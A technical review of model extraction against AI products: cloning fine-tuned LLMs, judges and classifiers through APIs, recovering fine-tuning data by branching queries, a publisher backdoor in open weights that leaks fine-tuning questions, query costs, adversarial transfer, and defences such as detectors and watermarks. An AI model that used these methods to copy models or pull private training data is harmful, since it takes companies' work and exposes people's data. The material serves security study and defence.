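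One study compared six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each attack used 1,000 queries to train a copy that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which belongs to the same family as the victim but doesn't share its weights. Training on the victim's complete answers gave the copy an average accuracy of 61.1% on six benchmarks. Its text scored 0.337 for similarity to the victim's, on a scale where unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. An attack called Model Leeching, which keeps only the short final answer from each response, produced a copy that was just as accurate but wrote much less like the victim, with a similarity score of 0.073.

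More queries didn't reliably improve the copies. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000, the copy trained on complete answers kept its accuracy but resembled the victim much less, while Model Leeching's copy became less accurate. The main results also omit the 8-billion-parameter model's score before the attack, so readers can compare the attacks but can't tell how much any of them improved the model.

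### Recovering the fine-tuning data

A company's fine-tuning examples can be worth more than the model. Experts may have written them, and an attacker who has them can repeat the fine-tuning on any base model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried to recover such examples by comparing a fine-tuned model with a base model. They mainly attacked LLaMA2-7B, with full fine-tuning on 3,000 maths problems, and CodeLlama-7B, with full fine-tuning on 3,000 coding tasks. In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows all or part of an instruction from the training data and tries to recover the matching response.

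Prompting a fine-tuned model with a training instruction rarely reproduces the training response. In a pilot test with another fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, none of 10,000 answers matched the training response exactly. But when the researchers supplied the correct response up to some point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. It had apparently learned much of the text but tended to diverge from it early. If the training response begins with the code keyword "def" and the model begins with "Here's", the rest is likely to differ too.

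The attack looks for the places where the model may have strayed.

1. The attacker sends the instruction and records the victim's answer, always taking the most likely token, along with each token's probability.
2. At up to ten tokens with a probability below 0.8, the attacker substitutes the second most likely token and lets the victim finish the answer from there.
3. The attacker gives a base model the same beginnings, to see how a model without the company's data would continue.
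4. From the victim's versions, the attacker keeps the one most like the base model's continuations and the one least like the victim's other versions.

Of the two answers the attack keeps, the first is meant to catch examples that the victim learned only weakly, and the second is meant to catch examples it learned thoroughly. Overlap with the true response was measured by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words and runs from 0 to 1. When the attacker knew the full instruction, the attack raised BLEU over plain querying from 0.390 to 0.445 for maths and from 0.651 to 0.676 for code. When the attacker knew only a quarter of the words in each instruction, the scores were 0.296 for maths and 0.614 for code.

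Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs the victim's base model. They repeated the maths attack on 100 instructions with three different base models.

| Attack | Base model used for comparison | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain querying | none | 0.387 | 0.758 |
| With branching | LLaMA2-7B, the victim's base | 0.465 | 0.795 |
| With branching | Gemma-7B | 0.463 | 0.800 |
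| With branching | ChatGLM3-6B | 0.455 | 0.793 |

The paper describes the true base as the best choice, but the differences are tiny for a sample of 100, and Gemma scored slightly higher on meaning. Even the worst of the three provided almost nine tenths of the improvement in word overlap. This makes sense because the base model in the attack only has to show how a model without the company's data would answer, and any competent model of the same period can do that.

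These scores may overstate how much the attack recovers. A model that is good at maths will often solve a known problem in much the same words as the training data, even if it has not memorised the solution. The attacker also needs token probabilities and an API that will continue an answer from a given beginning. Li, Wang and colleagues checked 14 providers and found that all but one returned token probabilities or planned to.

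The recovered examples were only slightly more useful than ordinary answers for training a new model. A model trained on 9,000 of them scored 12.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 11.0% for one trained on answers from plain querying. Both scores are very low by current standards. Liu and colleagues' copy trained on complete answers scored 85% on the same test, probably in large part because it started from a much better model.

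The publisher of the base can also attack more directly. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes how a publisher can plant a hidden instruction, or backdoor, in an open model before release. Several popular training programs, including Hugging Face's TRL, by default train a model to predict both the users' questions and the answers in the data. A company that fine-tunes the tampered model this way teaches it those questions. The publisher can later use the hidden instruction to make the company's model repeat them through an ordinary API. The attack worked on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen and Llama models, and recovered a substantial part of the private data. It works only on models built from the tampered weights, because other models don't contain the backdoor.

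An attacker who knows none of the company's training data can still learn what subject it covered. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned on data from five domains, including medicine and code. A simple classifier identified the domain from a model's written answers 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Companies usually advertise what their model is for, so this matters mainly when the training data covers a subject the product description leaves out.

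If the company publishes its fine-tuned weights, the attacker can use the difference between them and the base weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses both sets of weights to search for data that would train the base model equally well. This method doesn't work on a model that customers can only query through an API, because the fine-tuned weights are secret.

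### Copying a judge

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, which score or rank other models' answers. A judging rule is an example of narrow behaviour that someone might want to copy. The copy only has to produce a score or a preference, so its agreement with the victim model is easy to measure.

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate five judges. Four were general models prompted to judge: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fifth, UniRRM-8B, was trained specifically to judge. The main copies started from Qwen3-1.7B or Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so none of them can have started from the same weights as the judge it imitated.

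The attacker collects several answers to each question and has the victim score each one from 1 to 10. If one answer gets an 8 and another a 5, the attacker also has a comparison between them without another query. These derived comparisons matched the victims' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time. To make good use of a limited number of queries, the attacker favours questions that are unlike those already sent, that the copy judges with low confidence, or for which the copy's judgment changes with the length or order of the answers.

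Against GPT-5.4, the attack used 600 queries. The table gives agreement with each general-purpose victim, averaged over two collections of questions.

| Victim | Same score, Qwen copy | Same score, Llama copy | Same preference, Qwen copy | Same preference, Llama copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 31.3% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.7% | 35.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.3% | 31.7% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
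| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | 45.3% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

The Qwen copy's lead in matching exact scores was slightly smaller against the Qwen victim than against the other three, and its lead in matching preferences there was in the middle of the range. This suggests that being from the victim's family helps little with this task. It doesn't rule out a benefit from sharing the exact base, because models in one family have similar training data and the same vocabulary but different weights.

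The size of the copy made a much clearer difference. On one of the two question collections, LoRA copies of GPT-5.4 matched its exact score 30.0% of the time when fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B and 49.8% when fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at most sizes.

Deriving comparisons from scores saves queries but doesn't always produce the best copy. When Sun and colleagues spent all 600 queries on direct comparisons instead, the copy's preferences matched GPT-5.4's 83.2% of the time on one question collection, compared with 77.1% for the full method. On the other collection, the full method did better, with a match rate of 78.3% compared with 75.3% for direct comparisons.

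UniRRM-8B is the victim most like a product that a company might build from open weights. The Qwen copy matched 83.6% of its preferences and the Llama copy matched 76.6%. Testing a copy built on UniRRM-8B's own base would also have been useful, since a well-informed attacker would consider using that base.

### Comparing the same base with a different one

The most direct comparisons come from research on distillation, where the teacher's owner cooperates. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates an answer, the teacher provides probabilities for each token, and the student is trained to match those probabilities more closely. An attacker can rarely do this, because it requires the victim's probabilities for text the victim didn't generate. But the results are still relevant to whether a student learns more easily from a related model.

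*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned small open models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen families to prefer bears, then distilled each of these teachers into students built on the same base or a different one. In 13 of 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from a teacher with a different base than from one with its own. In five of those 13, the different-base teacher had the weaker preference, so teacher strength doesn't fully explain the result. The pairs that transferred less of the preference than the same-base pair all involved Pythia-160M, a very small model.

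That comparison keeps the student fixed and changes the teacher, whereas an attacker faces a fixed victim model and can choose any base model for the copy. A preference for bears is also much simpler than most behaviour a company would sell.

Two other papers found that learning from a teacher in a different model family is harder when the goal is better reasoning. *CompassOPD* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B gained little from a teacher in the newer Qwen3.5 family. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a much better 35-billion-parameter one hardly helped, and on several benchmarks the student's scores stayed the same or fell slightly. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student improved by imitating a teacher from another family, but it improved more through ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher. The paper suggests that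 direct imitation works less well when the two models reason in very different ways.

In these reasoning experiments, even teachers from the student's own family differed from the student in weights and size. The results therefore concern similar reasoning habits, which a shared base would also provide, rather than identical weights. An attacker can reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the copy on the victim's written answers, as *CompassOPD* did for its cross-family student.

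Using a different base model matters less here than in the StolenLoRA attacks on image classifiers, where a different backbone sometimes made the copy almost useless. This is probably because a written answer spells out the behaviour to be copied. If a legal model's answer explains why a contract clause is void, any competent language model can learn from the explanation, whereas the bird classifier gave probabilities for unrelated photographs without explaining them. The exact base therefore probably matters most for language models when the prompts are meaningless or the answers very short, but the published extraction experiments don't test this.

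### Renting the same closed base

A company can also fine-tune a model whose weights it never sees. Some providers of closed models, including OpenAI, have sold fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version and runs it on the provider's machines. If anyone can buy this service, an attacker can query the company's product, upload the answers as training examples, and get a copy fine-tuned from the same starting weights as the company's model.

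An attacker who rents the same base model as the victim may start from a better model than any open one. The provider's standard training procedure probably makes the attacker's and victim's models even more alike. Cloud and colleagues used rented versions of GPT-4.1 nano in their work on subliminal learning, so a shared base can affect what one model learns from another even when neither customer can inspect the base.

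However, the attacker can't compute the base's internal features or gradients, and so can't use methods that rely on them. The attacker also can't download the copy, which remains subject to the provider's prices and rules, and the provider can switch it off. The provider may also have records of both the victim's answers and the attacker's training file, and could compare them. An attacker who wants to avoid this can train an open model on the same answers. Nobody else would control that copy, but it wouldn't share the victim's base.

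There seems to be no published extraction experiment in which the victim and the copy are both fine-tuned from the same closed model through its provider's service. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run and would show whether sharing a base model with hidden weights helps the attacker more than starting from an open model of similar quality.

### Why distilling a frontier model is different

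News reports about model theft usually concern frontier models, whose bases are private. The attacker then has no near-copy to start from and often wants a broad range of abilities rather than one company's speciality, which takes far more data. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, seeking abilities such as coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. That is more than 25,000 times as many queries as the judge attack on GPT-5.4 used. The judge attack didn't have a shared base either, so the gap reflects the difference in ambition as much as the value of a shared base.

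In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on only 500 answers from GPT-4.1 about medicine or cybersecurity. They started with a few questions, and GPT-4.1 answered each one and proposed related topics to ask about next. Fine-tuning raised the average score on six benchmarks by 4.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 2.6 for the 4-billion one and 2.8 for the 9-billion one. The largest gain was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the smallest model went from 36.1% to 45.6%. Part of this gain may come from getting better at answering exam questions rather than from new medical knowledge. With a different way of choosing the questions, the smallest model's average fell by 2.9 points.

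Many frontier models don't show the full reasoning behind their answers, which is a further obstacle to extraction. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) gets around this by training a separate model to write plausible reasoning that leads to a given answer. The attackers used this model on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, with up to about 10,000 queries, and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on the invented reasoning. Making more queries produced better reasoning to train on.

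In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained to imitate a proprietary model mostly learn its style. They fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the results, which sounded confident and well organised, but the models became little more accurate and hardly improved on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well.

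The warning about style is still a reason to test copies on real tasks, but the general conclusion is less well supported now. Liu and colleagues' Model Leeching copy shows that a copy can gain ability without style, and the medical results show that training on a few hundred answers can raise accuracy as well as change the tone. Today's open base models also contain much more knowledge than those of 2023, so a copy may need to learn only how to use it.

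The 2023 argument by Gudibande and colleagues was always weaker for narrow targets. They found that imitation worked much better on a specific task when the training answers covered it. An open model that a company has lightly fine-tuned for one job is such a target, and the attacker can download the open model as it was before the company's training.

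## What a copy costs and what the attacker gains

Copying a narrow fine-tuned model usually costs between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars in API fees. For many tasks, an attacker could also cheaply label some data and fine-tune the same public backbone without querying the victim's model. The attacker therefore gains most from copying when the victim's training data is hard to get or required expert labeling.

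### What the queries cost

Krishna and colleagues estimated the price of their attacks from Google's rates for analysing text. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) did the same for classifiers of reviews, news stories and blog posts.

| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, small attack | 9,427 | $5 |
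| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7 |
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | $62 |
| AG News | 112,000 | $112 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 |
| BoolQ, large attack | 471,350 | $516 |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 |

The cheapest attack gave a poor copy, but some of the others were good value. The Trustpilot copy, made using Amazon reviews as queries, cost $22 and reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the victim. The blog copy cost $7 and reached 88.2%, compared with the victim's 97.1%. At IBM's rates, which were three times as high as Google's, the blog attack would still cost only $21.

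These prices have hardly changed. The $62 for SST-2 corresponds to $1 per 1,000 queries after 5,000 free ones. Google still bills this kind of analysis in units of 1,000 characters, according to its *Cloud Natural Language pricing*. A third-party product page, *Cloud Natural Language*, lists the rate as $1 per 1,000 units, so the same attack would still cost about $62, or $67 without the free allowance. Krishna and colleagues also priced a million translation queries of 100 characters each at $2,000. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a rate of $20 per million characters, with the first 500,000 free, so those queries would now cost $1,990.

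Google didn't sell services for MNLI, SQuAD or BoolQ, so Krishna and colleagues estimated query costs from its rates for similar text analysis. A specialist company might charge much more, but an attacker can pay less by spreading queries over several accounts with free allowances or sending them through a public web page that uses the model.

Some of the attacks on image classifiers and frozen backbones are even cheaper. Recovering a two-class head on a frozen BERT-base takes 769 queries, which cost 77 cents at $1 per 1,000. Orekondy and colleagues found that image services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so the 10,000 queries used against the LoRA-tuned image classifiers would cost $10 to $20.

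Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that reports characteristics of faces. They spent about $30 on queries and got a copy with 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. They made the test labels by screening the service's own answers by hand, so this figure partly measures how often the copy agrees with the service. A copy using a small ResNet-34 did about as well as one using a much larger ResNet-101.

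Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked four live services in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*. Two were Clarifai's own filters for unsuitable pictures. The other two were classifiers that Microsoft's Azure trained on labelled pictures the researchers uploaded. The table shows the highest agreement they report for each service.

| Service | Queries | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
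| Clarifai, safe or unsafe for work | 1,800 | $2.16 | 95.1% |
| Clarifai, five kinds of content | 960 | $1.15 | 85.1% |
| Azure, 17 kinds of flower | 1,500 | $3.00 | 50.0% |
| Azure, 43 traffic signs | 4,000 | $8.00 | 47.2% |

Zhao and colleagues started their copies from a ResNet-50 they had pretrained on the attacker's own unlabelled pictures, not from a public backbone known to match the victim's. The pretraining method teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture. This step mattered more than the number of queries. After 1,080 queries to the safe-for-work filter, a copy with pretraining agreed with the victim 91.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a copy without it, which is about the level of guessing. An attacker who downloads a good backbone gets useful features without doing this pretraining.

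### Labelling the data instead

The fair comparison is between buying answers from the API and buying labels from people, since the backbone is free either way.

Krishna and colleagues trained BERT-large on a tenth of each task's real training data, with correct labels. They also made copies with various numbers of Wikipedia queries, so the results can be compared.

| Task | Real labelled examples | Score | Score with as many queries | Queries needed to match |
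|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,735 | 90.4% | 89.6% | under 13,500 |
| SQuAD | 8,760 | 84.1 F1 | 72.4 F1 | 44,000 to 88,000 |
| MNLI | 39,270 | 81.9% | 68.0% | not reached with 3.9 million |

A real labelled sentence was worth fewer than two queries on SST-2, while a real question was worth between five and ten on SQuAD.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, give a simple way to turn such figures into money. They write the cost of either route as the number of examples times the price of obtaining and labelling each one. If k queries replace one labelled example, and the query inputs are free, copying is cheaper when

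k × q < l + c,

where q is the price of a query, l the price of a label and c the cost of collecting a real input. Shafran and colleagues quote 4 cents per label from Amazon at 2024 prices. With queries at a tenth of a cent and free inputs, copying is cheaper as long as fewer than 40 queries replace one label.

By this measure, the 6,735 labels for SST-2 would cost about $270 and the equivalent queries about $13. That saving is large in relative terms, but about $260 is little compared with the pay of anyone able to carry out the attack. The SQuAD queries would cost between $57 and $115, so labelling would be cheaper only if someone could write and answer each of the 8,760 questions for about a cent. For MNLI, no number of these queries would be enough.

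An attacker who generates pictures from scratch can easily lose money. Shafran and colleagues consider an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that needs 20 million artificial queries. That is 333 queries for each of the dataset's 60,000 pictures, far above the break-even limit of 40. At a tenth of a cent each, the queries would cost $20,000, while labelling the whole dataset would cost about $2,400. The attacker would avoid a loss only if the API charged no more than 0.012 cents per query.

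They also calculate that an attacker who already has 3,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures can pay up to 80 cents per query and still spend less than $2,400. This overstates the benefit of copying, because the attacker could have the pictures labelled for $120. The API would label them for about $3, saving about $117.

The victim's answers also seem to contain little of value beyond the label. Shafran and colleagues trained models on part of the victim's own training data, using the victim's probabilities, its top answers or the correct labels. Accuracy was nearly the same with all three, for CIFAR-10 and for a BERT-base trained on MNLI, and training was no faster with the victim's answers. The probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had few real inputs and had to use quite different ones.

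Access to realistic inputs matters more than access to the victim. When He and colleagues sent each victim its own training texts without the labels, all four copies came within 0.3 points of the victim's accuracy or exceeded it. A large customer may already have such inputs. A shop that has paid for an API to classify 100,000 of its own customers' reviews has 100,000 realistic queries with their answers, and can train a copy on them without paying for more queries.

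### Where labels are expensive

When a company builds on a public backbone, its own contribution is mostly its data and labels, so a copy takes the value of these. The loss is small if anyone could label similar data for a few hundred dollars, but much larger if labelling requires a doctor or a lawyer, or if nobody outside the company can obtain the inputs.

Zhao and colleagues quote a price of $6 per picture from the labelling company Scale, 150 times Amazon's price. At $6 a label, copying a model is cheaper than labelling data even when it takes thousands of queries to replace one labelled example. Shafran and colleagues generally think the threat from extraction is exaggerated, but they name medical data as an exception.

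Orekondy and colleagues' eye-disease classifier was trained on 34,100 photographs of retinas, each graded by severity. At $6 each, those grades would cost about $205,000. The attacker made a copy by querying the classifier with 60,000 ImageNet photographs, which would cost $60 to $120 to send. The copy kept 82% of the victim's accuracy, compared with 34% for guessing. A copy made with the victim's own retina photographs kept 93%. So even unrelated photographs let the attacker copy much of what the victim had learned from expensive grades, although neither model was accurate enough for a clinic to rely on.

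Private data can also be valuable because there is so much of it. Jagielski and colleagues used a victim model that was trained on a billion Instagram images and reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet. An attacker can't get those images for what labels normally cost, but can pay for the model's predictions on other images. The same applies to a bank's fraud records or a software company's support tickets, provided the attacker can find inputs similar enough to get useful outputs.

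At the other extreme, a small set of ordinary labels is hardly worth stealing. The Azure flower classifier was trained on a dataset of only 1,360 pictures, which would cost $54 to label at Amazon's price. Zhao and colleagues sent the classifier more than 1,360 queries, and their copy still agreed with it only 50% of the time.

### Using a copy to fool the victim

A copy can be useful to an attacker even if it would make a poor product. The attacker can search it for *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, and then try them on the victim. The search may take thousands of steps and usually needs the model's gradients, which an API doesn't provide. With a copy, the attacker can compute gradients directly and run every step without querying the API.

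He and colleagues tested this on their BERT classifiers. They used the copy's gradients to find the words that most influenced its answer, then added typos to them, such as "0h" for "oh". When each copy was made from as many queries as its victim had training examples, the victims misclassified 35.5% of the altered Yelp reviews, 47.5% of the news stories, 48.6% of the Trustpilot reviews and 64.9% of the blog posts. Their error rates on unaltered text were between 2.9% and 14.5%.

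Better copies generally made the attacks more effective. With five times as many queries, the error rate rose to 43.3% on Yelp, 53.6% on news and 76.5% on blogs, though it fell slightly on Trustpilot. The copy's gradients also helped, since three methods of altering text without them caused errors on only 16% to 26% of the news stories.

Sharing the victim's backbone mattered much more for these attacks than for the copy's accuracy. He et al. tested all four pairings of BERT-base and BERT-large as victim and copy on the news task.

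| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Victim's errors on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

On average, matching the backbone improved the copy's accuracy by half a point but raised the victim's error rate on altered text by 13 points. The experiment covers a single task, and the two BERTs differ in both size and weights. Still, the increase in the victim's errors is one of the largest benefits of a shared backbone in any text experiment, probably because fine-tuning preserves many of a backbone's weaknesses. If a misspelling badly distorts BERT-base's features for a word, it probably does so in every classifier built on BERT-base.

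If that explanation is right, an attacker might be able to skip the extraction and look for weaknesses in the public BERT. The results from He and colleagues don't show whether this would work, because all the altered texts came from copies. One good control would be a BERT that the attacker had fine-tuned on other news stories without querying the victim. Another would be to put the same number of typing errors in randomly chosen words, since some texts may simply have become hard to read. The improvement with more queries suggests that copying helps, but doesn't show how much.

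An attacker may be able to fool a model built on a frozen public image backbone using only the public network, without copying or querying the model. Chen and colleagues identify a backbone with pairs of images whose features match. An attacker could adapt this method by slightly altering a photograph until its features match those of a photograph from another class. The model should then give both the same label. This is harder than Chen and colleagues' task because the altered picture must stay close to an ordinary photograph, while their images could look like anything, including noise. The attack also becomes less reliable once the company fine-tunes the backbone.

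A copy then has two advantages. It has learned some of the changes that fine-tuning made, and its head shows roughly where the victim's boundaries between classes lie, so a smaller alteration may be enough. Zhao and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with copies made from 2,000 queries. They altered each picture x in one step,

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL),

which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the copy's loss L. With ε = 0.06, pictures made on the two copies that agreed with the victim on 70% to 76% of images fooled it 83% of the time. For two copies with 41% to 45% agreement, the success rate was 51% to 59%. With ε = 0.15, all four succeeded 86% to 90% of the time. Random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so at that strength the pictures had probably lost most of their usable content.

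Attacks built on the copies also transferred less well when the attacker lacked pictures from the victim's training set. In a second experiment, where the attacker queried the victim with unlabelled pictures of other kinds of objects, the best success rate at ε = 0.06 was 33%.

### Learning about private training data

A copy might also help an attacker learn about the people or documents in the victim's training data. In *membership inference*, for example, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Krishna et al. and Zhao et al. both say that extraction could leak training data, but neither group tested for this.

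The attacker builds the copy from public weights, query inputs and the victim's answers, so it can't contain information about the private data that those answers didn't already reveal. An attacker testing one medical record should do at least as well by sending it to the victim as by sending it to the copy. A copy helps mainly with attacks that need gradients or very many trials, such as gradually constructing an input that the model treats as typical of a class.

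The risk depends on how closely the copy reproduces the victim. If the attacker solves for the head on a frozen backbone, the copy gives the same answers as the victim, so it leaks everything those answers leak. Copies of fully fine-tuned models probably leak less, because traces of individual records should show up in the victim's peculiarities, and Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD copies picked up few of those peculiarities.

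Attackers may not need a copy of a text-generating model to extract its training data. The attacks that recover fine-tuning examples query the victim model directly and use the public base model only as a reference, if at all.

### Which products are most exposed

A product is badly exposed if it is both easy to copy and expensive to build, or if an attacker can profit from fooling it. The ranking below is a judgement based on the experiments so far, since nobody has measured all these products in the same way. It assumes the company has no special defences.

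| Product | Exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with expert labels, a frozen public backbone and precise probabilities | Very high | About as many queries as the backbone has features recover the head, often for a dollar or two |
| Fully fine-tuned classifier with expert labels and inputs that are easy to collect, such as contracts or plant photographs | High | The attacker can send realistic inputs and get expert labels for a fraction of a cent each |
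| Filter for spam or unsuitable pictures | High | A copy can cost a few dollars, and even an imperfect one helps to find inputs that get through |
| Narrow text generator or judge built on open weights | Fairly high | Each written answer teaches the copy a lot, and several public bases work about equally well |
| Medical classifier whose inputs are private | Medium | The labels are very valuable, but unrelated queries give a clearly worse copy |
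| Classifier that compares sentences or answers questions about a passage | Medium | Made-up queries teach the copy slowly, though an attacker with real inputs avoids this problem |
| Sentiment or topic classifier for everyday text | Low | It is easy to copy, but labelling new data is also cheap |
| Model with long further training for a broad range of skills | Low | The public base provides less of the ability, and copying the rest may take millions of queries |

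## Defences when the backbone is public

The exposure ranking assumes that a company has no special defences. In their survey of extraction, Zhao and colleagues list many defences, including altered answers, watermarks and anomaly detection, and note that companies have trouble choosing among them. A public backbone weakens most of these defences, because an attacker who already has most of the model needs fewer answers from the API. A defence that makes an attack ten times as expensive also achieves little if a copy would otherwise cost $5, because the attacker still pays only $50.

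### Returning less information

A company can block algebraic recovery of a frozen head by returning only the top class, because the recovery needs probabilities. The effect of this defence on copies trained in the ordinary way varies greatly.

Returning only hard labels, without probabilities, barely weakened the BERT attacks. With Wikipedia queries, the copies lost less than a point of accuracy on SST-2, MNLI and BoolQ, and agreement on BoolQ rose from 72.5% to 73.0%. Krishna and colleagues conclude that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence. Atli and colleagues tested it against Knockoff Nets, with fine-tuned ResNet-34 victims, and got much more varied results.

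| Task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy, all probabilities | Copy, top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic5 (retinas) | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

On the bird dataset, the copy recovered 0.71 of the victim's accuracy when the attacker received probabilities and 0.23 when it received only hard labels. Atli and colleagues attribute such losses to the number of classes. A hard label leaves out far more information with 200 classes than with two. If the answers were evenly spread, the SST-2 attacker also collected about 34,000 hard labels per class, while 100,000 photographs give at most 500 per bird species.

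But the number of classes can't fully explain the losses, since the traffic-sign copy lost less than a point with 43 classes and the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with ten. The losses also depend on how much the attacker still has to learn and whether the queries reveal it. On SST-2, BERT's public features already capture most of what the task requires, so many one-bit answers are enough to find the decision boundary. Telling 200 similar bird species apart requires learning much more, and a species name alone reveals little when the photograph shows no bird.

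The StolenLoRA results fit this explanation. With generated bird pictures and the victim's own backbone, withholding the probabilities lowered the copy's score by 8 points, compared with 37 in Atli and colleagues' experiment.

Hard labels therefore protect best when a task has many similar classes and the attacker lacks relevant inputs. They also make the product less useful, for example to a customer who wants to send uncertain cases to a human. Some services compromise by returning a short list of labels. Atli and colleagues cite Clarifai, which returned the top ten, and Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to 20 of more than 10,000.

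### Detecting suspicious queries

Krishna and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell genuine inputs from extraction queries, using the victim's raw scores and last-layer features. When it flags a query, the API returns a random answer. They trained the classifier only on genuine inputs and Wikipedia-based queries, but it also recognised queries made of random words. On MNLI, it was right 99.3% of the time with Wikipedia queries, 99.1% with random words and 87.4% with genuine inputs whose words had been shuffled. On SQuAD, all three figures were at least 98.8%.

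If a service receives a million genuine queries a day from paying customers, even a 1% error rate means that 10,000 of them get random answers. The rate could be higher in practice, because customers often send inputs unlike the company's training data.

A victim model can also learn to reject nonsense queries. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. A BERT-large victim trained on it labelled 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries unanswerable. On real questions that had answers, the victim scored 82.1 F1, while the copies trained on its responses to these queries scored 26.6 (random words) and 67.6 (Wikipedia).

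Krishna and colleagues point out that the attacker can see these rejections and discard most of them. To get as many answered questions as the original SQuAD attack, the attacker would need about 4.7 times as many Wikipedia queries or 36 times as many random ones. That would raise the earlier cost estimate of $115 to roughly $540 for Wikipedia queries, which is still affordable, or to an expensive $4,100 for random ones.

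For images, Atli and colleagues built a detector from a frozen public ResNet-101 and a linear head, which a company can train in minutes on an ordinary processor. It learned to separate the victim's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The detector caught 93% of the other ImageNet photographs that an attacker sent to the bird classifier, 96% for CIFAR-10 and 99% for traffic signs and retinas, and it accepted equally high shares of genuine pictures. On Caltech-256, it caught 63% of attack queries and accepted only 56% of genuine ones. Photographs from another public collection gave almost the same results, with 61% caught and 59% accepted on Caltech-256.

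Caltech-256 is difficult because its everyday objects look like the contents of ImageNet. This reflects a limit on every detector that judges one query at a time. Let P be the distribution of customers' inputs, Q the distribution of the attacker's, and S the set of inputs that the detector flags. Then

Q(S) − P(S) ≤ d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The left-hand side is the share of attack queries caught minus the share of genuine queries wrongly refused. It was 86 points for the birds and 19 for Caltech-256. If the attacker sends the same kinds of input as customers do, d is 0, and a detector that catches 90% of attack queries must also refuse 90% of genuine ones.

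A shared backbone makes this evasion easier because an attacker who needs only a thousand queries can take the time to collect realistic images, or can generate them. Wang and colleagues used a standard distance measure to compare the images in each attack with the victims' training data. For the birds, the distance was 51.4 for web photographs and 2.1 for StolenLoRA's generated images. A detector trained to recognise generated images might still catch them, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

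### Marking copies

A company that can't prevent its model from being copied may still be able to prove that it was. In *watermarking*, the company has its API return wrong answers to a few randomly chosen queries and keeps a record of them. A copy trained on these answers may memorise them, so the company can later send the same queries to a suspected copy and check whether it gives the same wrong answers.

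Krishna and colleagues planted wrong answers for 0.1% of queries, which means about 393 in the MNLI attack and 88 in the SQuAD attack.

| Task | Copy | Passes over the data | Planted answers repeated | Score on real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | without watermark | 3 | 2.8% | 77.8% |
| MNLI | with watermark | 3 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | with watermark | 10 | 87.2% | 76.8% |
| SQuAD | without watermark | 3 | 0.0% | 86.2 F1 |
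| SQuAD | with watermark | 3 | 5.7% | 86.3 F1 |
| SQuAD | with watermark | 10 | 74.7% | 84.8 F1 |

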